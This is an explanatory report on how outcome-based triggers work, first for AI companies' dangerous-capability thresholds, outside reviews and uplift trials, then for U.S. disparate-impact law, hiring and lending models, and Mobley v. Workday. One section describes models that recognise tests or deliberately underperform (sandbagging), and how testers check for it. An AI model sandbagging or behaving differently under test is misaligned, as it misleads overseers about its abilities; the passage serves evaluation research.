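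METR's figures also show how large a safety margin would have to be. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they would roughly triple in six months, the longest interval Anthropic allows between risk reports. If a model were just below the threshold at the start of that period, its successor could be far above it by the end. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. But both requirements depend on the company first recognising that the new model is significantly more capable or riskier.

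An early version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company removed it in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Google DeepMind keeps a buffer without a fixed size, and says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the current buffer. That is more flexible, but outsiders can't tell whether the buffer is big enough. A buffer of known size, even a rough one, would at least let them notice when a company had used it up.

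### From written answers to the laboratory

A model can also do well in a written test and still give little help to someone working in a laboratory. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes a sequence of increasingly realistic tests. Companies can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they consider safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they can test for a particular skill that amateurs lack. In the most realistic tests, novices carry out a harmless simulation of the dangerous process, some with a model's help and some without.

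Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this last kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Only about nine people completed them, so the difference means very little.

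The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of the time didn't have a huge effect, but they could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. A company that waits for proof of danger could reasonably do nothing after such a result, but it would need a larger trial if it had to rule the danger out.

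The result is a reason not to read too much into written tests. In the Opus 4 trial, the model's help multiplied scores for written plans by about 2.5. The laboratory trial showed no sign of an effect that large, though the two trials used different tasks and can't be compared directly. The result is much weaker evidence about current models, because the laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025 and companies had released better models by the time the results came out the following February. Trials with people are probably too slow to decide whether a particular model can go on sale, but they are more useful for checking whether the faster tests measure anything that matters.

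### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the model is trying to perform well. But a model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or it might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

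Deliberate failure makes tests less able to show that a model is safe. A hundred failures are strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it tried to succeed each time, but if it was failing on purpose, repeating the test adds no evidence. Tests remain just as able to show that a model is dangerous, because a model can't solve a task by pretending.

Testers have several ways to check whether a low score reflects a model's real ability. They can check whether the score comes from refusal or deliberate failure, compare results from different kinds of test, and see whether the model does suspiciously badly in one subject given its general ability. They can also examine the model's internal workings, or train it briefly on the task to bring out abilities it has not shown. None of these methods is certain to work against a model that is good at hiding its abilities, so a company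 that relies on a low score should be able to explain why it believes the model tried.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder for a model to fake than test results. Google DeepMind allows itself to judge whether a model has reached its research thresholds partly by how much the model speeds up the company's own work, and Anthropic does much the same. A model that concealed its research ability would have to do poor work every day for people who know the subject well. But this evidence comes only after the company has started using the model internally, which is late for a danger that begins with internal use. It is also unsuitable for biological weapons, because a company cannot wait to see whether its customers succeed in making them.

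### Outside reviewers

Independent evaluators are the obvious answer to the complaint that companies assess their own work, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that they can help. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly disagreed, concluding that the report did not adequately support this claim. Without METR, which had access to the private version of the August report, readers would also not have learned how close the acceleration was to two.

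The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but without this evidence the public has METR's opinion as well as Anthropic's and cannot check either.

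Reviews also tend to come after the decision. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and it hopes eventually to have reviews finished before its board considers the matter. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report came out and four days before the launch of Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that it has concluded crosses the research threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not cross that threshold, even though the company as a whole has met it by expectation, so on a literal reading this duty does not yet apply. However, outside review is also among the steps Anthropic plans to take once it meets the threshold, and leaving it out would be hard to justify.

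## When does a measured disparity create legal duties?

U.S. discrimination law has used observed outcomes as a trigger for more than fifty years. It bans disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. In some fields it also bans disparate impact, an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups caused by a rule that is neutral on its face. A disparate treatment claim depends on why a company acted as it did, but a disparate impact claim starts with a measured gap, so it can apply to hiring software whose makers never thought about race or sex.

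### From Griggs to a three-step test

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case from North Carolina. For most of its jobs, Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work, and both excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

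Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out before criticising how the government has applied them:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
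3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, and far fewer women than men pass the test. If staff lift 40 kilograms every day, the employer has a good defence. If the heaviest parcel weighs 15 kilograms, the employer will probably lose. If some parcels are heavy but a test at 25 kilograms selects equally good workers, an applicant could win at the third step. The disparity could be the same in all three cases. It obliges the employer to justify the test, and the result depends on how well the employer justifies it.

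The worker also has to identify the hiring practice that caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were nonwhite, while most workers in its other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the practice behind it. The Court also required workers to persuade it that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that second requirement in 1991 but kept the first.

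### How large a gap counts?

In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a threshold called the four-fifths rule. An investigator divides each group's hiring rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity. Courts also consider statistical significance, which depends on how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. A common test calculates

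z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hiring rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the hiring rate for everyone together. If both groups really had the same chance of a job, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

An employer that hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. The overall hiring rate is 42.5%, which makes the bottom of the fraction about 0.07, so z is 0.15/0.07, or about 2.15. Both tests find a disparity, but they can easily disagree:

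| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | Yes | 2.15 | Yes |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.96 | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | No | 2.83 | Yes |

The small employer in the middle row fails the four-fifths rule, although chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The large employer passes, although chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as its own. If it had hired women at the men's rate, 200 more would have jobs, compared with 15 at the employer in the top row. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both problems. They advise agencies to be careful with small numbers, and to take differences that pass the rule seriously if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms.

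The ratio also depends on whether the investigator counts approvals or rejections. A lender that approves 99% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.96, but it rejects Black applicants five times as often as white applicants.

A small employer may take a long time to produce a significant result. If ten men and ten women apply each month and the employer hires 50% of the men and 35% of the women, it needs about 84 applicants of each sex before the expected z reaches 1.96, which takes more than eight months. With rates of 50% and 48%, it needs about 4,800 of each, which takes 40 years.

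### Compared with whom?

A significant gap can still mislead if the two groups applied for different jobs. Imagine an employer with two vacancies to fill many times over:

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Office job | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Total | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The employer treats men and women identically in each job, but the combined totals give a ratio of 0.43 and a z-score of 3.7 because most of the men applied for the job that was easier to get. Totals can also hide a real gap if women mostly apply for the easier job and do worse than men in both.

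Investigators must also choose whether to compare the people hired with those who applied or with those who might have. Suppose Black people make up 40% of a city's adults, 20% of a company's applicants and 20% of the people it hires. There is no disparity between the company's applicants and its hires. But relative to the city's adult population, the company hires Black people at three-eighths the rate of everyone else. Applicant figures exclude people who never wanted the job, but they also exclude people whom an unfair requirement discouraged from applying. This supports the Court's use of statewide figures in *Griggs*, since men without a diploma had little reason to apply to Duke Power.

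New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it, partly over the evidence it requires to show a disparity. The association claims that the rule lets a challenger rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require the gap to be large or statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If that reading is accurate, the trigger would be easy to meet, and a lender's liability would depend largely on how courts treat its justification.

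### Missing data on race, age and disability

Measuring a disparity requires data on which group each person belongs to. For mortgages, federal law makes lenders report and publish loan-level data, so outsiders can look for disparities. For most other loans, lenders do not ask about race. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, found that lenders usually estimate it instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Regulators have accepted this method, which gives lenders less reason to collect better data. It does not help with disability, for which data are much harder to get.

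Errors in estimating applicants' race can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the applicants labeled white are really Black, and a fifth of those labeled Black are really white, the measured approval rates will be 57% and 48%. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for instance if they mainly affect the richer members of one group.

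Data on employment are becoming scarcer. Since 1966, federal rules have required larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The requirement covers tens of thousands of private employers, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (ABC News, 2026). In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end it (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports never showed which applicants were rejected, so they could not prove a case by themselves. But the EEOC had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, and without them it will rely even more on complaints from people who suspect discrimination.

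### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruiting software from Workday, and says every one rejected him. Some rejections came within hours. BIN News' *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he sued Workday in February 2023, claiming that its AI tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, older people and people with disabilities. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim go ahead.

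Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not traits such as race, and that its customers make the hiring decisions, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The point about qualifications, if true, would be a strong answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it would not defeat a claim of disparate impact, since Duke Power's diploma requirement did not mention race either. The plaintiffs point out that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, from which a model could infer his race even without a variable for it.

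In May 2025 the court allowed a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over to join the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" at that stage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that such approval lets the parties gather evidence about the group, after which the employer usually asks the court to break up the group and the judge looks more closely. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

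More than 15,000 people have joined the age group, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. Its arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, are mostly about whether anyone can measure a disparity:

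- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the challenged features scored or ranked them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the parties exchanged do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.
- The case covers three features, built by two companies and configured by each customer, and thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers.
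- Applicants describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

The lack of age data is a serious problem for a claim about age. Differences between employers matter too, because pooling thousands of vacancies can create or hide a gap. The comparison between employers is less persuasive, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the software was biased. Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and its customers made about 27 million offers, so more than nine in ten applications led to no offer. It would be more useful to check whether the gap between groups is wider where the features are on.

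The system received almost a million applications a day, so sample size should not be a problem. The delay comes from the litigation. No court has yet considered whether the tools cause an unlawful disparity. A hearing on who can sue together is due on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley filed the case, and employers may have changed their software several times by then.

### How lenders look for fairer models

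Lenders often test a model for disparities before they use it, by running it on data about past borrowers. The disparity is then an evaluation result, and the lender can fix the model before using it to reject anyone. Black and colleagues trace this practice to the way regulators supervise lenders. The EEOC mostly waits for complaints, whereas regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can inspect any lender covered by the law, even without suspecting wrongdoing. The lenders' staff worried more about those inspections than about lawsuits. One lawyer said the bank would not carry out its review without the legal risk.

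A typical lender first sorts its models by risk and checks most thoroughly those that set prices or decide who gets a loan. Staff review the input variables, sometimes with red, yellow and green lists, and then compare outcomes between groups. If they find a disparity they consider important, they search for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller disparity.

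Some lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Most of the people interviewed described a much weaker method, in which lenders remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Several said this no longer works for complex models. That fits Talia Gillis's finding, from a simulation of mortgage lending, that restricting inputs does not reliably reduce disparities.

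The law does not set how much performance a lender must give up, and many lenders refuse to give up any. One interviewee described modellers who score a model at 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad and reject an alternative that scores 0.49, a loss of 2%. The same interviewee noted that lenders may let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a smaller loss to reduce discrimination. Executives usually make the final decision, and they can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

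Lenders also worry that using race to fix a disparity would itself be disparate treatment. Many therefore keep demographic data, and even test results, away from the people who build the models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, so they cannot use repeated runs to work out applicants' race.

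Practices differ widely among lenders. One often does no statistical testing of ordinary credit models because its staff are confident they could justify any gap, while others mainly produce documents to satisfy an inspector. The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators, and people describing their own employer's fairness work may describe it too favorably. The study is still good evidence that inspections get lenders to look for disparities, but much weaker evidence that lenders remove the ones they find.

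A duty to test also solves a problem with disparity triggers, which on their own give companies a reason not to test. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that a company that tests voluntarily may increase its legal risk, because the results could be used against it. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw the same disincentive in triggers based on dangerous capabilities. Inspections weaken it by making a missing test a problem for the company too.

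### The federal retreat

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law since these interviews. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the EEOC to take all "appropriate action" to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC had earlier backed Mobley's case against Workday.

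In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Private citizens have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so once an agency drops its rule, nobody else can enforce it.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that from 21 July 2026 the regulation states that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, which lenders know as the "effects test". A lender still may not deliberately use a neutral variable as a stand-in for race. Choosing postcodes to exclude Black borrowers would be illegal, but under the new rule a lender could use postcodes because they predict default, whatever the effect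 on Black borrowers.

In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review. The government's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January, according to the National Law Review.

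These changes affect what agencies do more than what the statutes require. Title VII still contains the three steps that Congress added in 1991, and workers can sue without the EEOC's support. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their hiring. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the Act applies to mortgages as well as rentals. The changes to Regulation B will probably matter most for credit cards, car loans and business loans, where outsiders also have the least data.

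It is up to the courts to decide whether the new Regulation B interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act correctly. Black and colleagues say courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued over the rule in October 2026. Their suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

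States have taken opposite approaches. New Jersey's rule covers employment, housing, home lending and contracting, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparity alone does not prove intent. A Texas regulator therefore needs other evidence of intent, such as internal messages, which outsiders can rarely see. A company that never measures its outcomes would leave little such evidence.

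### Do outcome triggers lead to quotas?

The main argument for the retreat is that companies will avoid a disparity trigger by hiring or lending according to race. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose June 2026 opinion told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional, argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer that could be sued over any of them has a reason to balance its hiring by race. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar claim about New Jersey, saying that lenders could best protect themselves by making the race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

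The employer that hired 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women could game the four-fifths rule by hiring five more women while keeping the same hiring test. The ratio of hiring rates would rise to exactly 0.80 and z would fall to 1.42. The employer would then pass both the four-fifths rule and the significance test, although the barrier to women would remain.

The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The firefighters who lost their promotions sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

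*Ricci* supports both sides, because it shows that a public employer acted on race to avoid liability and that the law forbids this in most cases. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court had already limited the benefit of adjusting the totals by holding that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test. That protection is weakened by the Uniform Guidelines, under which agencies usually do not examine each step of a hiring process whose overall result is balanced. An employer more worried about the EEOC than about private lawsuits would therefore have had some reason to watch the total.

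Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

Lenders' behaviour offers some evidence, mostly against the quota claim. The lenders in Black and colleagues' study withheld data on race from their modellers, rejected fairer models over tiny losses of performance and wrote memos to justify the disparities that remained. Giving a business justification was easier for them than meeting a quota. Hiring could be different, since a manager can change a few decisions more easily than a bank can rebuild a model. Neither side has comparable evidence about employers.

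The pressure towards quotas depends largely on how hard it is to justify a disparity. If almost no justification is good enough, companies will try to have no disparities. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would remove this pressure by making disparities very easy to justify. It would presume that practices such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Duke Power might have met that standard, because its managers believed that their requirements would improve the workforce in general. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

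Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends a more demanding standard in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain, and that the legal test for any screening tool should be whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, the disparity is mainly a reason to check whether the tool works. A tool that works badly also harms the employer, so the check can be worthwhile even if nobody intended to discriminate.

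Supporters of the effects test in lending also point to persistent gaps. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that applicants of colour were still refused mortgages more often than white applicants in 2023, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. This suggests that differences in finances do not fully explain the gap. But the effects test has applied to this market for decades, so the gap is also a reason to doubt how much the test achieves.

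For AI, the hardest practical question may be who has to find the less discriminatory alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the person suing to produce specific evidence of one that works equally well. That is feasible for a lifting test, but an applicant proposing a better hiring model would need the company's training data and a way to test the result. New Jersey's rule, as the Mortgage Bankers Association describes it, instead makes a housing provider or lender prove that no less discriminatory option existed. No company can try every possible model, so a strict version of that duty would be impossible to meet. A company could reasonably be expected to show that it searched, and to report how many models it tried and how much worse the fairest one performed than the one it chose. The more careful lenders already record this for their inspectors.

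## Does restricting a model's inputs prevent discrimination?

Workday's defence is that its software uses only job qualifications. This relies on the intuitive idea that a model cannot discriminate by race if race is not one of its inputs. The simplest input rule bans the protected trait itself. A stricter rule also bans proxies, which are variables such as postcode that can stand in for the trait. The strictest rule allows only variables on an approved list.

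In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting a lender defend its algorithm by showing that none of the inputs was a close substitute, or proxy, for a protected trait, but it dropped the idea from the final rule in 2020. Regulation B still forbids lenders from deliberately using a proxy in place of race.

### How a model rebuilds a trait

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. It does not record anyone's group, but it knows whether they live in the north or the south and whether they shop at the Red or the Blue supermarket. In the north, Red stocks the food that group B prefers, and in the south, Blue does. Wherever they live or shop, 5% of group A and 15% of group B will default.

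| District and supermarket | Group A | Group B | Share in group B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, Red | 20 | 80 | 80% | 13% |
| North, Blue | 80 | 20 | 20% | 7% |
| South, Red | 80 | 20 | 20% | 7% |
| South, Blue | 20 | 80 | 80% | 13% |

Neither variable is a proxy by itself, because half the people in each district and half of each supermarket's customers belong to group B. A reviewer who checked the variables one at a time would therefore approve both. Together, however, they identify a person's group 80% of the time. A model that uses the variables in combination will learn the default rates in the last column, and its average predicted risk will be 11.8% for group B and 8.2% for group A. That 3.6-point gap is more than a third of the real ten-point difference, even though the trait is not one of the model's inputs.

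A better check is to train a second model to predict a person's group from all the inputs at once. The law professor Talia Gillis did this with data on mortgage applicants in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). The score she used runs from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect. The other variables scored 0.84 for predicting whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for predicting whether the applicant was married. Most of those variables were traditional in lending, so a lender that also had shopping histories could probably predict these traits better.

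Gillis also argues that ordinary loan data are better than postcodes at predicting whether a borrower is Black, which would leave little reason to single out postcodes, the best-known proxy. But the scores printed in the article show the opposite, with 0.79 for the loan data and 0.86 for postcodes. Unless the two labels are swapped, postcodes are the stronger proxy. Banning them would still leave a lender with data that predict race far better than chance.

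A high score does not prove that a lending model uses this information. Income and debt help predict race, but they also help predict repayment, and a rule banning every input related to race would leave lenders with very few to use.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis's main evidence comes from a hypothetical lender based on real mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected unusually detailed records of about 3,000 applications from 1990, including applicants' race, finances and employment.

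The records do not show who later defaulted, so Gillis had to simulate defaults. The first step was to model which applications the lenders had approved, using about 50 characteristics but not race. Gillis assumed that applicants with a low chance of approval had a high chance of default, then adjusted the probabilities so that the default rate among approved borrowers matched a published figure for real mortgages. Each borrower's probability was then used to draw an outcome at random. Gillis trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict default using 2,000 of these simulated borrowers and tested it on another 2,000.

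Race was not an input to the model, but the model still predicted higher risk for minority applicants than for white ones. Gillis then also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but did not close, and it narrowed partly because the model became worse at distinguishing between borrowers of any race. Gillis shows these gaps only in graphs, so it is hard to say how much removing the ten variables narrowed them.

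The simulation is good evidence that gaps persist under an input ban, but weaker evidence that models reconstruct race from other inputs. Race played no direct part in the simulated defaults, so reconstructing it would have done little to improve a model's accuracy. The gap remained because the groups differed in other ways that predicted default. Using approvals to simulate defaults is also a problem because, if lenders in 1990 unfairly rejected minority applicants, the simulation may have recorded those applicants as risky.

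An approved list could make a lender's predictions less accurate, as happened when Gillis limited the lender to a few traditional variables, such as income and debt. In 2010 nearly a fifth of American adults had no credit record or one that a standard model could not score. A lender might accept some of them if it looked at their rent payments, but a list of traditional variables would not let it do so.

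### When removing race widens the gap

Removing a variable can also make a gap larger. Gillis, who developed the simulation method with Jann Spiess, explains that the same fact can mean different things for different groups, and a model can account for this only if its inputs include group membership. For example, Gillis notes that college attendance can mean something different for minority applicants if colleges discriminate against them.

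In a hypothetical example, a lender has 800 white and 200 minority borrowers. Half of each group have high earning ability and default 5% of the time, and the rest default 15% of the time. Among those with high ability, 80% of white borrowers and 40% of minority borrowers went to college. Among the rest, 20% of white borrowers and 10% of minority borrowers did. The lender can see who went to college but cannot see ability.

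| What the model uses | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, minority |
|---|---|---|
| College and race | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| College only | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| Neither | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A model that uses race as an input learns that not going to college is a weaker sign of default risk for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. Among those who did not go to college, 11% of minority borrowers default, compared with 13% of white borrowers. Without race, the model predicts the same risk, about 12.5%, for everyone who did not go to college. It then rates minority borrowers as riskier on average, although both groups default at the same rate overall.

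Including race would probably widen the gap where race has a direct relationship with default, so Gillis does not conclude that lenders should always include it. Even where including race helps, Gillis questions whether it would be legal.

### The input accountability test

The lender could also close the gap by dropping college, as the last row of the table shows. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a test for when an input must be dropped. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards because it wanted them to be strong. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but it rejected height and weight as measures of strength because the prison system had not shown how they related to the strength the job needed.

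The input accountability test turns that reasoning into statistics:

1. Confirm that the target, in this case strength, is a legitimate reason to treat people differently.
2. Split each input into a part that varies with the target and a remainder.
3. Check whether the remainder is correlated with membership of a protected group. If it is, exclude the input.

For height, the second step amounts to fitting the equation

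height = a + b × strength + e

where e is the remainder. Suppose that men and women who can lift the same weight differ in average height by 10 centimetres. Then e differs by sex and height fails the test, because a height rule would reject women who are strong enough for the job. A lifting test whose errors were no worse for women than for men would pass, even if far fewer women met the standard. The test therefore permits a disparity that comes from the target itself and forbids one that comes from measuring the target badly.

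In the lending example, college attendance is not an acceptable input because white borrowers were twice as likely to have attended as minority borrowers of the same ability. Excluding it removes the gap in predicted risk between the two groups, but the lender must then assign everyone a 10% risk, including people it could have identified as 7% risks.

Gillis and Spiess doubted that anyone could judge a machine-learning model by its inputs, because a common method chose different variables each time they ran it on a different sample of the same data. Bartlett and colleagues reply that a lender eventually has to put one model into use, and that a regulator can test that model's fixed set of inputs. This is a good answer to the instability objection.

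The accountability test can miss combinations of inputs. District and supermarket would each pass, because neither is related to the group by itself. The test would detect the problem if someone thought to treat the pair as a single input, but 40 variables can form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Bartlett and colleagues list interactions among proxies as one of the challenges in implementing the test.

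The test can also be too strict. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass it, and thinks it might rule out personalised loan prices altogether. Suppose borrowers in group A typically earn $80,000 and pay $30,000 a year on existing debts, while equally reliable borrowers in group B earn $60,000 and pay $10,000. Both have $50,000 left. Income and debt payments each fail the test because they differ between equally creditworthy people in the two groups. But a lender that subtracted debt payments from income would treat the groups identically.

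A badly chosen target can also cause discrimination. Bartlett and colleagues describe an algorithm from the insurer UnitedHealth that helped hospitals direct resources to the sickest patients. It used the cost of care to measure sickness, but Black patients had historically cost less than white patients with the same illnesses, so they received worse care. An input that tracked cost perfectly would have no remainder, so it would pass the test. Somebody therefore has to question the target before testing the inputs.

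### Testing prices before anyone pays them

Gillis proposes that regulators test a lender's prices rather than its model's inputs. After the lender chooses its data and trains its model, the regulator would run the finished pricing rule on a dataset of hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices across groups. The regulator need not share the dataset with the lender in advance, and withholding it would make it harder to tune a model to pass.

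Gillis suggests two comparisons. In one, the regulator could check whether borrowers who are alike in the ways that ought to matter, such as income and existing debt, get the same price regardless of race. This is less restrictive than an approved list of inputs, because the lender can also use rent payments or anything else that does not create a large gap between similar people. But someone has to decide which characteristics make borrowers similar. Almost any model passes if they include everything that predicts default, and including credit scores may build a past disadvantage into the comparison.

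The other comparison is with the lender's old method or some other baseline. The CFPB took this approach with Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one and reported that its own model approved 27% more applicants, with average interest rates 16% lower. A later agreement with the CFPB required Upstart to report its model's accuracy for each group. This kind of comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to allow a model at first, but Gillis warns that existing practice is a low standard in the long run and suggests that regulators raise the baseline over time.

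These are usually called outcome tests, but they take place before the lender quotes anyone a price, much as AI companies run safety tests before releasing a model. This avoids much of the delay in a case like *Mobley v. Workday*. Their results still depend on which hypothetical borrowers are chosen. A pricing rule that relies heavily on property values might show little disparity in a town where all homes are worth about the same, and a large one in a divided city.

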